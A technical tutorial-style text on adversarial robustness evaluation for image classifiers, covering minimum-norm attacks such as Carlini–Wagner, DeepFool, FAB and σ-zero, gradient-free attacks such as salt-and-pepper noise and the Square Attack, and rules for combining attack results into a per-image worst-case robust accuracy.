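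A rough estimate of the smallest change that fools a classifier can be misleading. In the DeepFool paper, a CIFAR-10 network was fine-tuned on FGSM examples, and DeepFool showed a loss of robustness after the first pass through the data. FGSM did not detect this loss, and it later overestimated the effect of the training.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner built on the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which minimised a weighted sum of the squared ℓ2 distance and the cross-entropy. They replaced the cross-entropy with a function of the logits. For an image x and a target class t, their ℓ2 attack looks for the image x′ that minimises

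$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x'),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

With κ = 0, f is positive while any other class scores higher than the target class, and zero otherwise. When f is zero, only the distance term contributes to the objective.

An untargeted version uses the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, which is the margin loss with its sign reversed. Carlini and Wagner instead ran the targeted attack against every wrong class and kept the result closest to the original input, which is slower but often more accurate. Scionis and colleagues point out that any misclassification from a targeted run counts in an untargeted evaluation, so the target only guides the search.

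Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for the objective f on MNIST. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but its average distance for the easiest target was 2.46, compared with 1.94 for the logit margin. Computing the same margin from probabilities worked less well, reaching the easiest target on 80% of images and the hardest on only 18%, while the logit version always succeeded. Their explanation is that objectives based on probabilities are nearly flat around the clean image and steep near the boundary, so no single value of c suits the whole path.

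**The constant c.** The toy classifier shows what c does. Moving a distance d in the best direction lowers the score by 5d, so with κ = 0 the untargeted attack minimises

$$d^2+c\cdot\max(1.4-5d,\;0)$$

The minimum is at d = 2.5c until it reaches the boundary at d = 0.28. With c = 0.1, the attack stops at d = 0.25, where the score is still 0.15, and finds no error. It reaches the boundary only if c is at least 0.112. If the developer divided the score by 100, the predictions would stay the same, but c would have to be at least 11.2.

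If c is too high, the first steps of the search move towards any misclassification and ignore the distance, so the search can end with a larger change than necessary. On Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but it made larger changes.

The right c differs from image to image, so the attack searches for it:

1. Pick a value of c and minimise the objective by gradient descent.
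2. If this produces an error, lower c. If not, raise it.
3. Repeat, narrowing the range each time, and return the closest misclassified image from all rounds.

Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps, or 200,000 steps in total, for one image and one target. In 92% of cases, the optimiser came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 steps, a tenth of a round. They suggest starting from several random points near the image, because gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum.

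**Keeping pixels in range.** Every pixel of x′ must stay between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step can confuse optimisers with momentum, which carry over part of their previous move. The attack avoids clipping by searching over a new variable w, with

$$x'_i=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big)$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid pixel. With the logit margin, tanh gave nearly the same average distance (1.94) as clipping after each step (1.95).

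The attack's changes can also be so small that rounding to whole colour levels undoes them. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded every result before counting it as a success, and where necessary repaired it by adjusting one pixel at a time.

The confidence κ sets how far the target class must lead before the attack stops. With κ = 0, the attack stops at the boundary. On the toy point, κ = 0.5 requires a score of −0.5 and raises the distance from 0.28 to 1.9/5 = 0.38. An evaluator measuring the smallest change should leave κ at zero. A higher value is useful when the example must survive some disturbance or fool a second model that the attacker cannot inspect.

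This extra work let the Carlini–Wagner attack find much smaller changes than DeepFool. The average ℓ2 distance to the closest error was 1.36 for Carlini–Wagner and 2.11 for DeepFool on MNIST, 0.17 and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 and 0.91 on ImageNet.

Carlini and Wagner also made ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions of their attack. The ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributed least. Plain gradient descent fails for ℓ∞ because the norm penalises only the largest change, so the search keeps swapping one large change for another. Their ℓ∞ attack instead penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% after each success.

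### Why defensive distillation failed

Defensive distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, typically 100, and drops the division when the network is in use. The network compensates during training by learning much larger logits. In Carlini and Wagner's replication, the average sum of the absolute logits rose from 5.8 to 482. At that scale the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero, as it does when a developer multiplies the logits by a large constant, so the earlier attacks had no gradient to follow.

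The logit margin keeps its gradient at any such scale. Multiplying the logits by 100 has the same effect on the objective as multiplying c by 100, so the binary search finds a smaller c. This is why the new attacks succeeded on every image in all three norms.

Distillation had a small effect, raising the average ℓ2 distance to the closest error from 1.36 to 1.7 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10. In a second test, Carlini and Wagner used a higher κ to make high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network, and these also fooled the distilled network.

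Dividing the logits by 100 again restores FGSM's gradient, but FGSM still failed on the distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### From distances to robust accuracy

Measured robust accuracy at a budget ε is the fraction of images whose distance exceeds ε. An image gets an infinite distance if the attack found no error on it, and zero if the model already misclassifies it. Setting the distance to zero matters for DeepFool because it looks for any label other than the model's own prediction, so on a misclassified image it may end at the correct label.

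Suppose five images have distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and infinity. Robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.25 and 40% at 0.5. An evaluator who checks only whether the attack succeeded would report 20%.

That success rate is almost useless as a measure of robustness. With no limit on the change, an attacker can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and a classifier that calls the result a dog is right. Carlini and Wagner counted a success "no matter how much change was required", so their attack could reach 100% even against a very robust network. Their result against distillation was informative because they also published the distances.

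*Not So Robust After All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2023) appears to count every DeepFool success, even when the change to the image exceeds the stated budget. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, the paper reports 82% accuracy under PGD, 86% under Carlini–Wagner and 12.7% under DeepFool. It also gives DeepFool's average distance on the ℓ2-trained network as 1.37, more than five times the budget. If only 12.7% of images withstood changes within the budget, those images would need an average distance of about 9, equivalent to shifting every colour value by 16% of its range. It is far more likely that the budget was not applied. A reader who assumed it was would conclude that DeepFool is much stronger than PGD and that the network has almost no robustness.

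Average distances can also mislead if they leave out failed attacks. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of objectives, the average distance for the hardest target was 2.93 with the probability margin and 6.03 with the logit margin. The probability margin looks twice as strong, but it succeeded on only 18% of images, presumably the easy ones. Counting each failure as an infinite distance and taking the median avoids this problem.

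### How settings make these attacks look weak

Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, tested whether compressing and decompressing an image removes adversarial changes. They used ten easily recognised ImageNet classes and five attacks, among them DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, and thresholded the distances correctly. Their results for the undefended models are nevertheless odd:

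| Attack on the undefended model | Allowed change | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ2 up to 4 | 94.4% | 80.3% |
| DeepFool | ℓ2 up to 4 | 54.1% | 75.2% |
| Iterative FGSM, 10 steps | ℓ∞ up to 2/255 | 11.1% | 15.8% |

For images of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 2/255 in every colour value has an ℓ2 length of about 3.04, so every image that iterative FGSM broke could also be broken within the ℓ2 budget of 4. The ResNet-50's true robust accuracy at that budget is therefore at most 11.1%, and Carlini–Wagner overstated it by at least 83 percentage points.

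The attack's settings are an obvious possible cause. Räber and colleagues fixed c at 1, without a binary search, and ran 50 steps. Carlini and Wagner ran 200,000, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* used 9 rounds of 1,000. With a single c, the attack also cannot adapt to the scale of the logits or to each image's distance. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 5.1% once the ℓ2 budget reached 32, so the attack found errors on nearly all images, but far from the originals. This is consistent with c being too high, or with the search ending before it could shrink the change.

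The settings are unlikely to explain everything. DeepFool has no c, and it ran with its usual 2% overshoot and up to 50 steps, far more than it normally needs. It still left 44.3% accuracy on the ResNet-50 at an ℓ2 budget of 32, almost the same as at a budget of 8. An attack that was merely imprecise would have kept finding errors as the budget grew. A problem in the implementation or the evaluation may have contributed.

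Räber and colleagues suggest that these two attacks were easier to defend against because they look for minimal changes. This explanation is plausible for attacks on the classifier alone. The slight distortion from compression can push an example that is just across the boundary back to the correct side, and all three compression methods restored accuracy to at least 97%. With κ = 0, the Carlini–Wagner attack was not designed to withstand such distortion. But the explanation cannot account for the weak results on the undefended models, where nothing distorted the examples.

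The weak attacks also changed the ranking of the defences. When the attacker also computed gradients through the compression step, the ResNet-50's accuracy under Carlini–Wagner at an ℓ2 budget of 4 was 97.2% with HiFiC and 95.8% with ELIC, both learned compression methods. Under iterative FGSM at 2/255, it was 61.3% with HiFiC and 78.5% with ELIC.

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues measured how sensitive the Carlini–Wagner attack is to its settings in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019). A learning rate ten times too high or too low worsened its results by almost 50%, and larger deviations made it useless. Reports of Carlini–Wagner results should therefore state the step count, learning rate and search over c.

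### FAB, DDN, Brendel–Bethge and FMN

Later minimum-norm attacks try to get closer to the true minimum than DeepFool, with less computation and tuning than Carlini–Wagner.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, kept DeepFool's linear approximation and repaired its main weaknesses. Their attack, FAB, differs in four ways:

- It finds the nearest boundary point that is also a valid image, whereas DeepFool ignores the pixel range and clips afterwards.
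- It projects both the current point and the original image onto the estimated boundary and moves to a weighted average of the two, which keeps the search close to the original.
- After finding an error, it goes a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues.
- It can restart from random points, and it ends with a short search along the line between the original image and the best example.

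FAB uses differences between logits and depends only on the direction and relative size of their gradients, so rescaling the logits doesn't change its result. On the CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% accuracy at 8/255. This fell to 2.5% when Croce and Hein rescaled the logits and chose a good step size. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% on the unmodified network.

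They also compared ℓ2 attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets each. The average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool, 45.1% under Carlini–Wagner and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. DeepFool's figure exceeded the best attack's by as much as 91 points, Carlini–Wagner's by up to 65 and FAB's by no more than 1.6. With 10 restarts, FAB averaged 36.4% and took about a third as long as Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10.

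PGD did slightly better than FAB in ℓ2 on the larger ImageNet images, with an average of 31.8% against 33.2%. The standard version of FAB needs a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation with a thousand classes, so Croce and Hein added a variant that considers one likely wrong class at a time.

The attack of Brendel and colleagues, usually called Brendel–Bethge, starts from a different image that the model already assigns to another class. It uses binary search to find the decision boundary between that image and the original, then moves along the boundary towards the original. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem to get as close as possible to the original while staying on the boundary, within the pixel range and within a maximum step length. The reasoning is that gradients tend to be most reliable near the boundary, even in models whose gradients are useless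 around clean images. The attack works in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and changing its one main setting by a factor of 100 in either direction worsened results by less than 15%.

DDN (decoupling direction and norm), by Rony and colleagues (2018), removes the constant c. It uses the gradient only for the direction of the change and sets the length separately, shortening it when the classifier makes an error and lengthening it otherwise. Brendel and colleagues compared all three ℓ2 attacks on six models, after trying up to 96 settings for each attack. The table gives the median distance, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

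| Model | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Reduced-size ImageNet, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

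On four of the models, a well-tuned Carlini–Wagner attack comes close to the best result. On the first model, it overstates the median distance almost threefold. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, more than half of that model's images would survive Carlini–Wagner, but fewer than half would survive Brendel–Bethge. DDN is much better than Carlini–Wagner on that model but worse on both ImageNet models, so DDN cannot simply replace Carlini–Wagner. Brendel–Bethge typically came close to its final result within 10 to 20 queries to the model, while Carlini–Wagner often needed several hundred.

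FMN, introduced by Pintor and colleagues in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), extends the idea of an adjustable length from ℓ2 to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Like PGD, it takes gradient steps inside a budget, but it tightens the budget when it finds an error and loosens it when it does not. An evaluator therefore gets a distance for each image without choosing ε in advance or searching over c. Recent work on attacks in other norms, such as *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), still cites DDN and FMN.

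## Salt-and-pepper noise and other attacks that use no gradients

FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner all follow gradients, so a model with misleading gradients can make all four fail. Salt-and-pepper noise, the fifth attack in the battery, needs only the model's predicted label. It also changes a few pixels by a large amount, whereas the usual versions of the other four spread small changes over the whole image. It is a very weak search method, but several much stronger attacks developed from the same idea.

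### How the attack works

Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, the documentation for version 1.8 of the library, describes a search that tries 100 noise levels between 0 and 1 and runs ten times. Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.salt_pepper* (2019), which takes the same two parameters, shows how such a loop can work:

1. Choose a noise level p, starting close to zero.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Turn the pixel black if the number is below p/2 and white if it is at least 1 − p/2.
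3. If the model still gives the right label, raise p and draw again.
4. If the model errs, keep the image, cap the noise level at 1.2 times the current p, and start again from a low level. From then on, skip any candidate that is no closer to the original than the best one so far.

The cap is somewhat above the successful noise level because a higher level usually, but not always, means a larger change. By default, Baidu's version stops at the first error, so it never reaches the narrowing in step 4. Foolbox 3 runs 1,000 steps and normally applies the same noise to all colour channels, so a pixel can turn black or white but not pure red.

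On the two-input classifier, with score 3·x1 − 4·x2 + 1 and the point (0.6, 0.35), there are four ways to replace a single input with an extreme value:

| Replacement | New score | Label flips? |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −0.4 | yes |
| x1 = 1 | 2.6 | no |
| x2 = 0 | 2.8 | no |
| x2 = 1 | −1.2 | yes |

A random replacement therefore succeeds half the time. Each successful replacement changes one input, which is the minimum possible in ℓ0. In ℓ2, the two successful replacements have lengths of 0.6 and 0.65, more than twice the true minimum of 0.28.

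### What ε means for this attack

Foolbox 1.8 uses mean squared distance by default, which ranks changes in the same order as ℓ2. With this default, the attack keeps the noisy image whose change from the original has the smallest ℓ2 norm, even if another has fewer changed pixels. For example, changing three pixels by 0.4 each gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.69, less than the norm of 1 for changing a single pixel by 1. The documentation for version 3 doesn't specify a norm for this attack. Rauber and colleagues ask users to state the library version and distance measure with every result, but papers often omit them.

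Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DDDM*, tested MNIST networks with all five classic attacks and three others. They give ε = 10 for salt-and-pepper noise without naming a norm. An ℓ2 budget of 10, which allows 100 pixels to flip from black to white, is far more plausible than a limit of ten pixels. The noise cut their undefended network's accuracy from 98.1% to 0.2%, whereas Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, measured 91% accuracy for an ordinary MNIST network when the same kind of noise could change 12 of the 784 pixels.

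A typical MNIST digit has an ℓ2 length of a little over 9, so an attacker with a budget of 10 can erase most digits. No classifier can be robust at that budget. The noise lowered accuracy more than DeepFool, which left 42.7% in the same table, but DeepFool had an ℓ2 budget of only 1.5.

### Why random noise is weak in many dimensions

On a linear model with d inputs whose weights all have the same absolute value m, FGSM lowers the score by εmd. If the changes have the same size but random signs, about half of them raise the score and half lower it, so most of the effect cancels out. The sum of d random terms of size εm is typically about εm√d. The ratio is

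$$\frac{\varepsilon m d}{\varepsilon m\sqrt{d}}=\sqrt{d}$$

For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

Repeated draws help little. If the noise has ten times the budget that FGSM needs to reach the boundary, a random draw must land 5.5 standard deviations out in the right direction, which happens about once in 65 million draws. The best of 1,000 draws is usually a little over 3 standard deviations out, so the noise still needs about 17 times FGSM's budget.

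The result also holds for unequal weights. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that any linear classifier withstands uniform random noise about √d times larger, in ℓ2, than the smallest adversarial change. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) finds the same scaling for Gaussian noise and for noise drawn uniformly from any ℓp ball, provided the weights are random.

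Even a limited search greatly reduces the size of the change an attacker needs. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who searches for the best change within a randomly chosen set of m directions. For linear classifiers, this reduces the required change from √d times the minimum to √(d/m) times. With 1% of the directions, the attacker needs a change only about ten times the minimum, regardless of the number of inputs.

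Real networks can depart far from the linear prediction. For 784 inputs, it implies that Gaussian noise must be about √d = 28 times as long as the best attack's change. On the ordinary MNIST network of Schott and colleagues, the noise needed a median ℓ2 length of 5.2, about five times the 1.1 that the best attacks needed. Noise that long probably takes the image well outside the region where a linear approximation holds.

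### Why a few large changes can break a model trained for ℓ∞

Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 trains the network on images in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.3. Salt-and-pepper noise can change a pixel by 1, and the training does not constrain the network's output for changes that large.

The problem is easy to see on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are black or white. Schott and colleagues point out that rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification gives much of the ℓ∞ robustness that adversarial training does. Rounding returns a black pixel to 0 if an attacker has raised it to 0.3, but leaves it white if the attacker has raised it to 1.

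An ℓ∞ budget also doesn't prevent a model from relying heavily on a few pixels. For example, two linear classifiers might both give an image a score of 20, one with a weight of 1 on each of 100 pixels and the other with a weight of 10 on each of ten pixels. The absolute weights add up to 100 in both cases, so the image is at an ℓ∞ distance of 20/100 = 0.2 from either decision boundary, and training for ℓ∞ robustness favors neither classifier. If all the pixels are mid-grey, turning one black or white changes it by 0.5, so an attacker must change 40 pixels to reach the first classifier's boundary but only 4 to reach the second's.

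When only k pixels change, random noise is weaker than the best perturbation of those pixels by a factor of about √k instead of √d, or roughly 3 for ten pixels. An attacker who can choose the pixels still has the advantage of picking the ones that most affect the classifier's output.

### The pointwise attack

Salt-and-pepper noise changes many pixels that don't contribute to the error. Schott and colleagues designed the pointwise attack to undo these changes. It adds noise until the model misclassifies the image, then resets the changed pixels to their original values one at a time, keeping each reset only if the image is still misclassified. It repeats this for the remaining changed pixels until no more can be reset without correcting the classification.

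Suppose the noise has moved the toy point to (0, 1), where the score is −3. Resetting x1 gives (0.6, 1) with a score of −1.2, which is still misclassified, so the attack keeps the reset. Resetting x2 as well would restore the correct label, so the attack stops with one changed input.

The result is minimal only in that undoing any single change would make the attack fail. The attack can drop pixels from its starting noise but cannot exchange one for a better pixel elsewhere, so running it several times from different noise helps. Schott and colleagues list their results as "10x". They tested six MNIST models, including two versions of their own defence, ABS, and the network that Mądry and colleagues trained for ℓ∞ robustness. ABS fits a generative model of each digit to the image and picks the class that fits best. The median in the table is the number of changed pixels at which the attack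 succeeds on half the images.

| Model | Noise: median pixels | Noise: accuracy at 12 pixels | Pointwise: median pixels | Pointwise: accuracy at 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44 | 91% | 9 | 19% |
| Network with rounded pixels | 44 | 88% | 11 | 39% |
| Nearest neighbour | 161 | 88% | 10 | 34% |
| Mądry et al. | 13.5 | 56% | 4 | 0% |
| ABS with rounded pixels | 158.5 | 96% | 36.5 | 82% |
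| ABS | 182.5 | 95% | 22 | 78% |

Mądry's network was the least robust of the six in ℓ0, behind even the undefended network. Salt-and-pepper noise alone revealed this weakness but greatly understated it. An evaluator who ran only that attack would have reported 56% robust accuracy at 12 pixels for a model that the pointwise attack broke on practically every image.

The noise attack also misranked the other models. It made the nearest-neighbour classifier look almost four times as robust as the ordinary network, while the pointwise attack found median perturbations of 10 pixels for the classifier and 9 for the network. Noise ranked plain ABS above ABS with rounded pixels, and the pointwise attack reversed that order. Adding the noise results to the pointwise results and taking the best attack for each image lowered one model's accuracy from 39% to 38% and left the other five unchanged.

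### Random searches that keep what works

The pointwise attack improves on noise by testing each change and keeping the useful ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) calculates the benefit of this principle in a simplified model. An image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful to the attacker. The attacker may change 20 pixels and succeeds if at least 10 of them are helpful. Independent random choices succeed at most about once in 70 million attempts. A search that swaps one random pixel at a time, and keeps the swap only if it improves the result, also uses no gradient but succeeds after about 300 steps on average.

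The Boundary Attack applies this idea in ℓ2 using only the predicted label. It starts from a heavily changed image that the model already misclassifies. At each step it moves a short distance in a random direction, keeping roughly the same distance from the original, and then a little towards the original. It accepts the new image only if the model still misclassifies it, and it adjusts both step sizes during the run. Like the Brendel–Bethge attack, it follows the decision boundary, but it uses no gradients and needs far more queries. Foolbox 3 allows 25,000 steps by default. Rauber and colleagues say its changes are as small as those of the best gradient attacks of the time. In the ℓ2 tests of Schott and colleagues, Mądry's network would have looked much more robust without this attack.

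The Square Attack (Andriushchenko et al., 2020) works within a fixed perturbation budget and uses the model's scores as well as its label. The ℓ∞ version picks a random square in the image, shifts each colour channel of that square uniformly by +ε or −ε, and keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead in score. The squares get smaller during the search. The attack can build up an error gradually because changes in the lead show whether a step has helped long before the label flips.

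Chen and colleagues reported that, with a budget of ε = 0.3, their undefended MNIST network kept 94.5% accuracy after 100 random draws of uniform noise per image, but 19.5% after 100 steps of the Square Attack. Part of the gap comes from the shape and size of the changes, because the Square Attack always uses the full ε, but both attacks work without gradients and had a similar number of attempts.

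### What current ℓ0 attacks add

Gradient attacks have trouble in ℓ0 because the number of changed values jumps from one whole number to the next and has no useful gradient. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced it with a smooth approximation:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta)=\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},\qquad \sigma=0.001$$

A change of 0.3 contributes 0.99 to this sum and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09, so the sum is close to the true count when every change is either large or zero. The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of inputs, together with the correct class's lead. After each step it sets every change below a threshold to exactly zero. The threshold rises while the image is misclassified, which removes more changes, and falls while the image is classified correctly. Unlike Carlini–Wagner, σ-zero doesn't need to search for a constant c.

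σ-zero found much smaller changes than earlier ℓ0 attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the median was 11 changed values out of 3,072, compared with 16 for Brendel–Bethge and 26 for FMN. On one robust ImageNet model its median was 13 values and Brendel–Bethge's was 14, but σ-zero took under 3 seconds per image and Brendel–Bethge over 200.

These figures are counts of input values, and each colour pixel has three values. Changing 11 values can therefore affect from 4 to 11 pixels. An evaluator who compares ℓ0 results has to check whether each budget is measured in values or pixels, as well as its size.

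*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts changed pixels and names a different standard, sparse-AutoAttack. This suite combines two versions of sparse PGD, a gradient attack, with Sparse-RS, which adapts the Square Attack's random search to sets of pixels. On CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, σ-zero left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images unbroken as the suite did. Cinà and colleagues had reported that σ-zero beat the same attacks in 17 of 18 comparisons, but they ran each attack separately, used fewer steps, and limited the number of changed values rather than pixels. A minimum-norm attack can be the best single choice for counting values and still be much weaker than a suite built for a fixed number of pixels.

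Using gradients strengthens attacks on some models and weakens them on others. On the ImageNet model XCiT, with 50 pixels to change, the gradient-free Sparse-RS left 40.3% of images correctly classified, while the gradient-based sparse PGD left 30.5%. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse PGD, that attack left 75–84% correctly classified and Sparse-RS only 35–61%. The 2026 paper therefore proposes a single attack, GRS, which uses gradients to suggest pixels but accepts a change only if it improves the true loss. In 17 of 18 settings, GRS came within one percentage point of sparse-AutoAttack or beat it, using less than half of the suite's maximum computation. When GRS accepted every suggestion, the share of images still correctly classified was 9 to 29 percentage points higher.

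ℓ0 attacks have a drawback for a real attacker, since bright isolated pixels are easy to notice. Unlike salt-and-pepper noise, the attack in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) reduces this problem by limiting the size of each change and altering pixels only where the image already varies a lot.

### Two uses of noise in a suite

Noise is a useful baseline because a gradient attack should beat it. On Chen and colleagues' undefended network, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, FGSM left 12.1% accuracy and PGD left 0%, far below the 94.5% under uniform noise. If noise lowers accuracy as much as the gradient attack or more, the evaluator should suspect a bug, poor settings or gradient masking before crediting the model with robustness. Both attacks need the same budget in the same norm, so salt-and-pepper noise should be compared with an ℓ0 attack such as σ-zero, or with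 an ℓ2 attack if the changes are measured in ℓ2.

Evaluators can also use noise to test how well a model handles ordinary corruption, such as dead pixels in a camera sensor or transmission errors. For this test, they fix the share of corrupted pixels, draw the noise once or a few times for each image, and report the average accuracy. The attack instead keeps drawing noise until the model misclassifies the image. Even if the model classifies 99% of an image's noisy copies correctly, a search through 1,000 copies will almost certainly find an error, and the image will count as broken.

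## How the results of several attacks become one robust accuracy

Running a suite produces a table with one row for each image and one column for each attack. Each cell records whether the model still classifies the image correctly. To report a single percentage, the evaluator has to combine the columns. In the ten-image example below, the same table gives 58%, 40% or 20%, depending on the rule used to combine them.

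### Three rules for combining attacks

Suppose the suite has K attacks and the test set has n images. Let s_a(i) be 1 if the model classifies image i correctly both before and after attack a, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy under attack a alone is

$$R_a=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_a(i)$$

Each way of combining these results gives the accuracy against a different kind of attacker:

| Rule | Formula | What the attacker does |
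|---|---|---|
| Mean over attacks | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_a R_a$ | Picks one attack at random for each image |
| Lowest single accuracy | $\min_a R_a$ | Uses the strongest attack on every image |
| Per-image worst case | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_a s_a(i)$ | Tries every attack on each image and keeps any success |

A white-box attacker has a copy of the model, so they can try every attack in the suite on an image, check the results, and use any attack that succeeds. Robust accuracy against the whole suite must therefore use the worst case for each image, counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

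The three figures always come in the same order. For any image, the minimum over attacks is at most s_a(i), whichever attack a is. Averaging over images shows that the per-image worst case cannot exceed any R_a, including the lowest, and the lowest R_a cannot exceed the mean. For a deterministic model and attacks that keep to the threat model, the true robust accuracy R* comes at the bottom:

$$R^{*}\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\min_a s_a(i)\;\le\;\min_a R_a\;\le\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_a R_a$$

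Adding an attack can never raise the per-image worst-case accuracy, because an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. The lowest single-attack accuracy cannot rise either, but it does not change if the new attack breaks only a few images, even if no other attack breaks them. The mean accuracy rises whenever the new attack is weaker than the current average, so an evaluator can make a model look more robust by adding weak attacks.

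### Ten images and five attacks

Take a model that misclassifies image 10 before any attack, so that image 10 counts against it in every row:

| Attack | Norm | Images it breaks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| PGD | ℓ∞ | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 40% |
| DeepFool | ℓ2 | 1, 2, 6 | 60% |
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ2 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 50% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | ℓ0 | 7 | 80% |

The mean accuracy across the five attacks is 58%, and the lowest accuracy under any single attack is 40%. Only two of the ten images, 8 and 9, are classified correctly under all five attacks, so the per-image worst-case accuracy is 20%.

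Without the noise attack, the mean would be 52.5%, the lowest single accuracy 40% and the per-image worst case 30%. Adding it raises the mean by 5.5 points, even though it breaks image 7, which no other attack does. That extra failure lowers the per-image worst case by ten points.

Removing FGSM and DeepFool would leave the 20% unchanged, because PGD breaks every image that FGSM breaks and Carlini–Wagner breaks every image that DeepFool breaks. An attack lowers a suite's robust accuracy only through the images that it alone breaks, however many it breaks in total.

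Real evaluations can show the same spread. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) ran eight ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2 on an MNIST network trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Accuracy was 98.9% under Gaussian noise and 18.2% under the Boundary Attack. The mean over the eight attacks was 69.0%, but the network classified only 13.6% of images correctly under all eight.

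Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to report the per-image figure in item 5.6 of their 2019 guidelines, partly because it rules out comparisons such as "A is more robust than B against attack X, and B is more robust than A against attack Y". Such comparisons mean little if one of the attacks is weak. AutoAttack also uses the per-image figure.

Carlini and colleagues also concede that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-image result. On a CIFAR-10 network by Maini and colleagues, PGD alone left 48.0% accuracy in ℓ∞, and adding three more ℓ∞ attacks did not lower it. But the gap can be substantial. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested an MNIST network with three ℓ1 attacks, which separately left 62.4%, 66.3% and 68.6% accuracy. Taking the worst case for each image lowered accuracy to 53.9%.

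Nobody can work out that figure from the three separate accuracies. If all the attacks break the same images, the per-image worst case equals the lowest R_a. If they break entirely different images, every loss adds up, and with a clean accuracy of C the result is

$$C-\sum_a (C-R_a)$$

or zero if this is negative. Tramèr and Boneh's network had a clean accuracy of 97.3%, so its per-image worst case could have been anywhere from 2.7% to 62.4%. If each attack had broken images independently of the others, about 30% would have survived. The actual 53.9% means that the attacks overlapped heavily but not completely. A paper that gives only a row of separate accuracies therefore leaves out the result that matters most.

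### Robust accuracy within each norm and across norms

The five attacks in the ten-image example belong to three threat models. Applying the per-image rule within each norm gives 40% for ℓ∞, 50% for ℓ2 and 80% for ℓ0. Applying it across all three norms gives the 20%, the model's union accuracy.

The 40% estimates the model's accuracy against an attacker who may change every pixel, but only slightly. The 20% applies to an attacker who may choose, for each image, between many small changes and a few large ones. If a developer promised robustness only in ℓ∞, the noise attack's success on image 7 does not refute the promise. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues ask people who attack a defence to stay within its stated threat model. A user who worries about all three kinds of change needs the union figure, and the per-norm results show only that it lies between 0 and 40%.

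Distances in different norms are not comparable, so a union of norms needs a separate budget ε_p for each norm p. If d_p(x) is the size, in norm p, of the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel image x, then x counts as robust only if d_p(x) > ε_p for every norm in the union. One large budget can therefore determine the result, so a union accuracy means little unless the evaluator also reports every budget and the accuracy under each norm.

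Tramèr and Boneh compared union accuracy with the average accuracy over norms. They consider the average useful for showing trade-offs between norms, but the union more appropriate for security. They trained MNIST networks on each of three norms separately and on all three together, with budgets of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 10 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ2. For joint training, they used either the adversarial examples from all three norms or only the most damaging one for each image.

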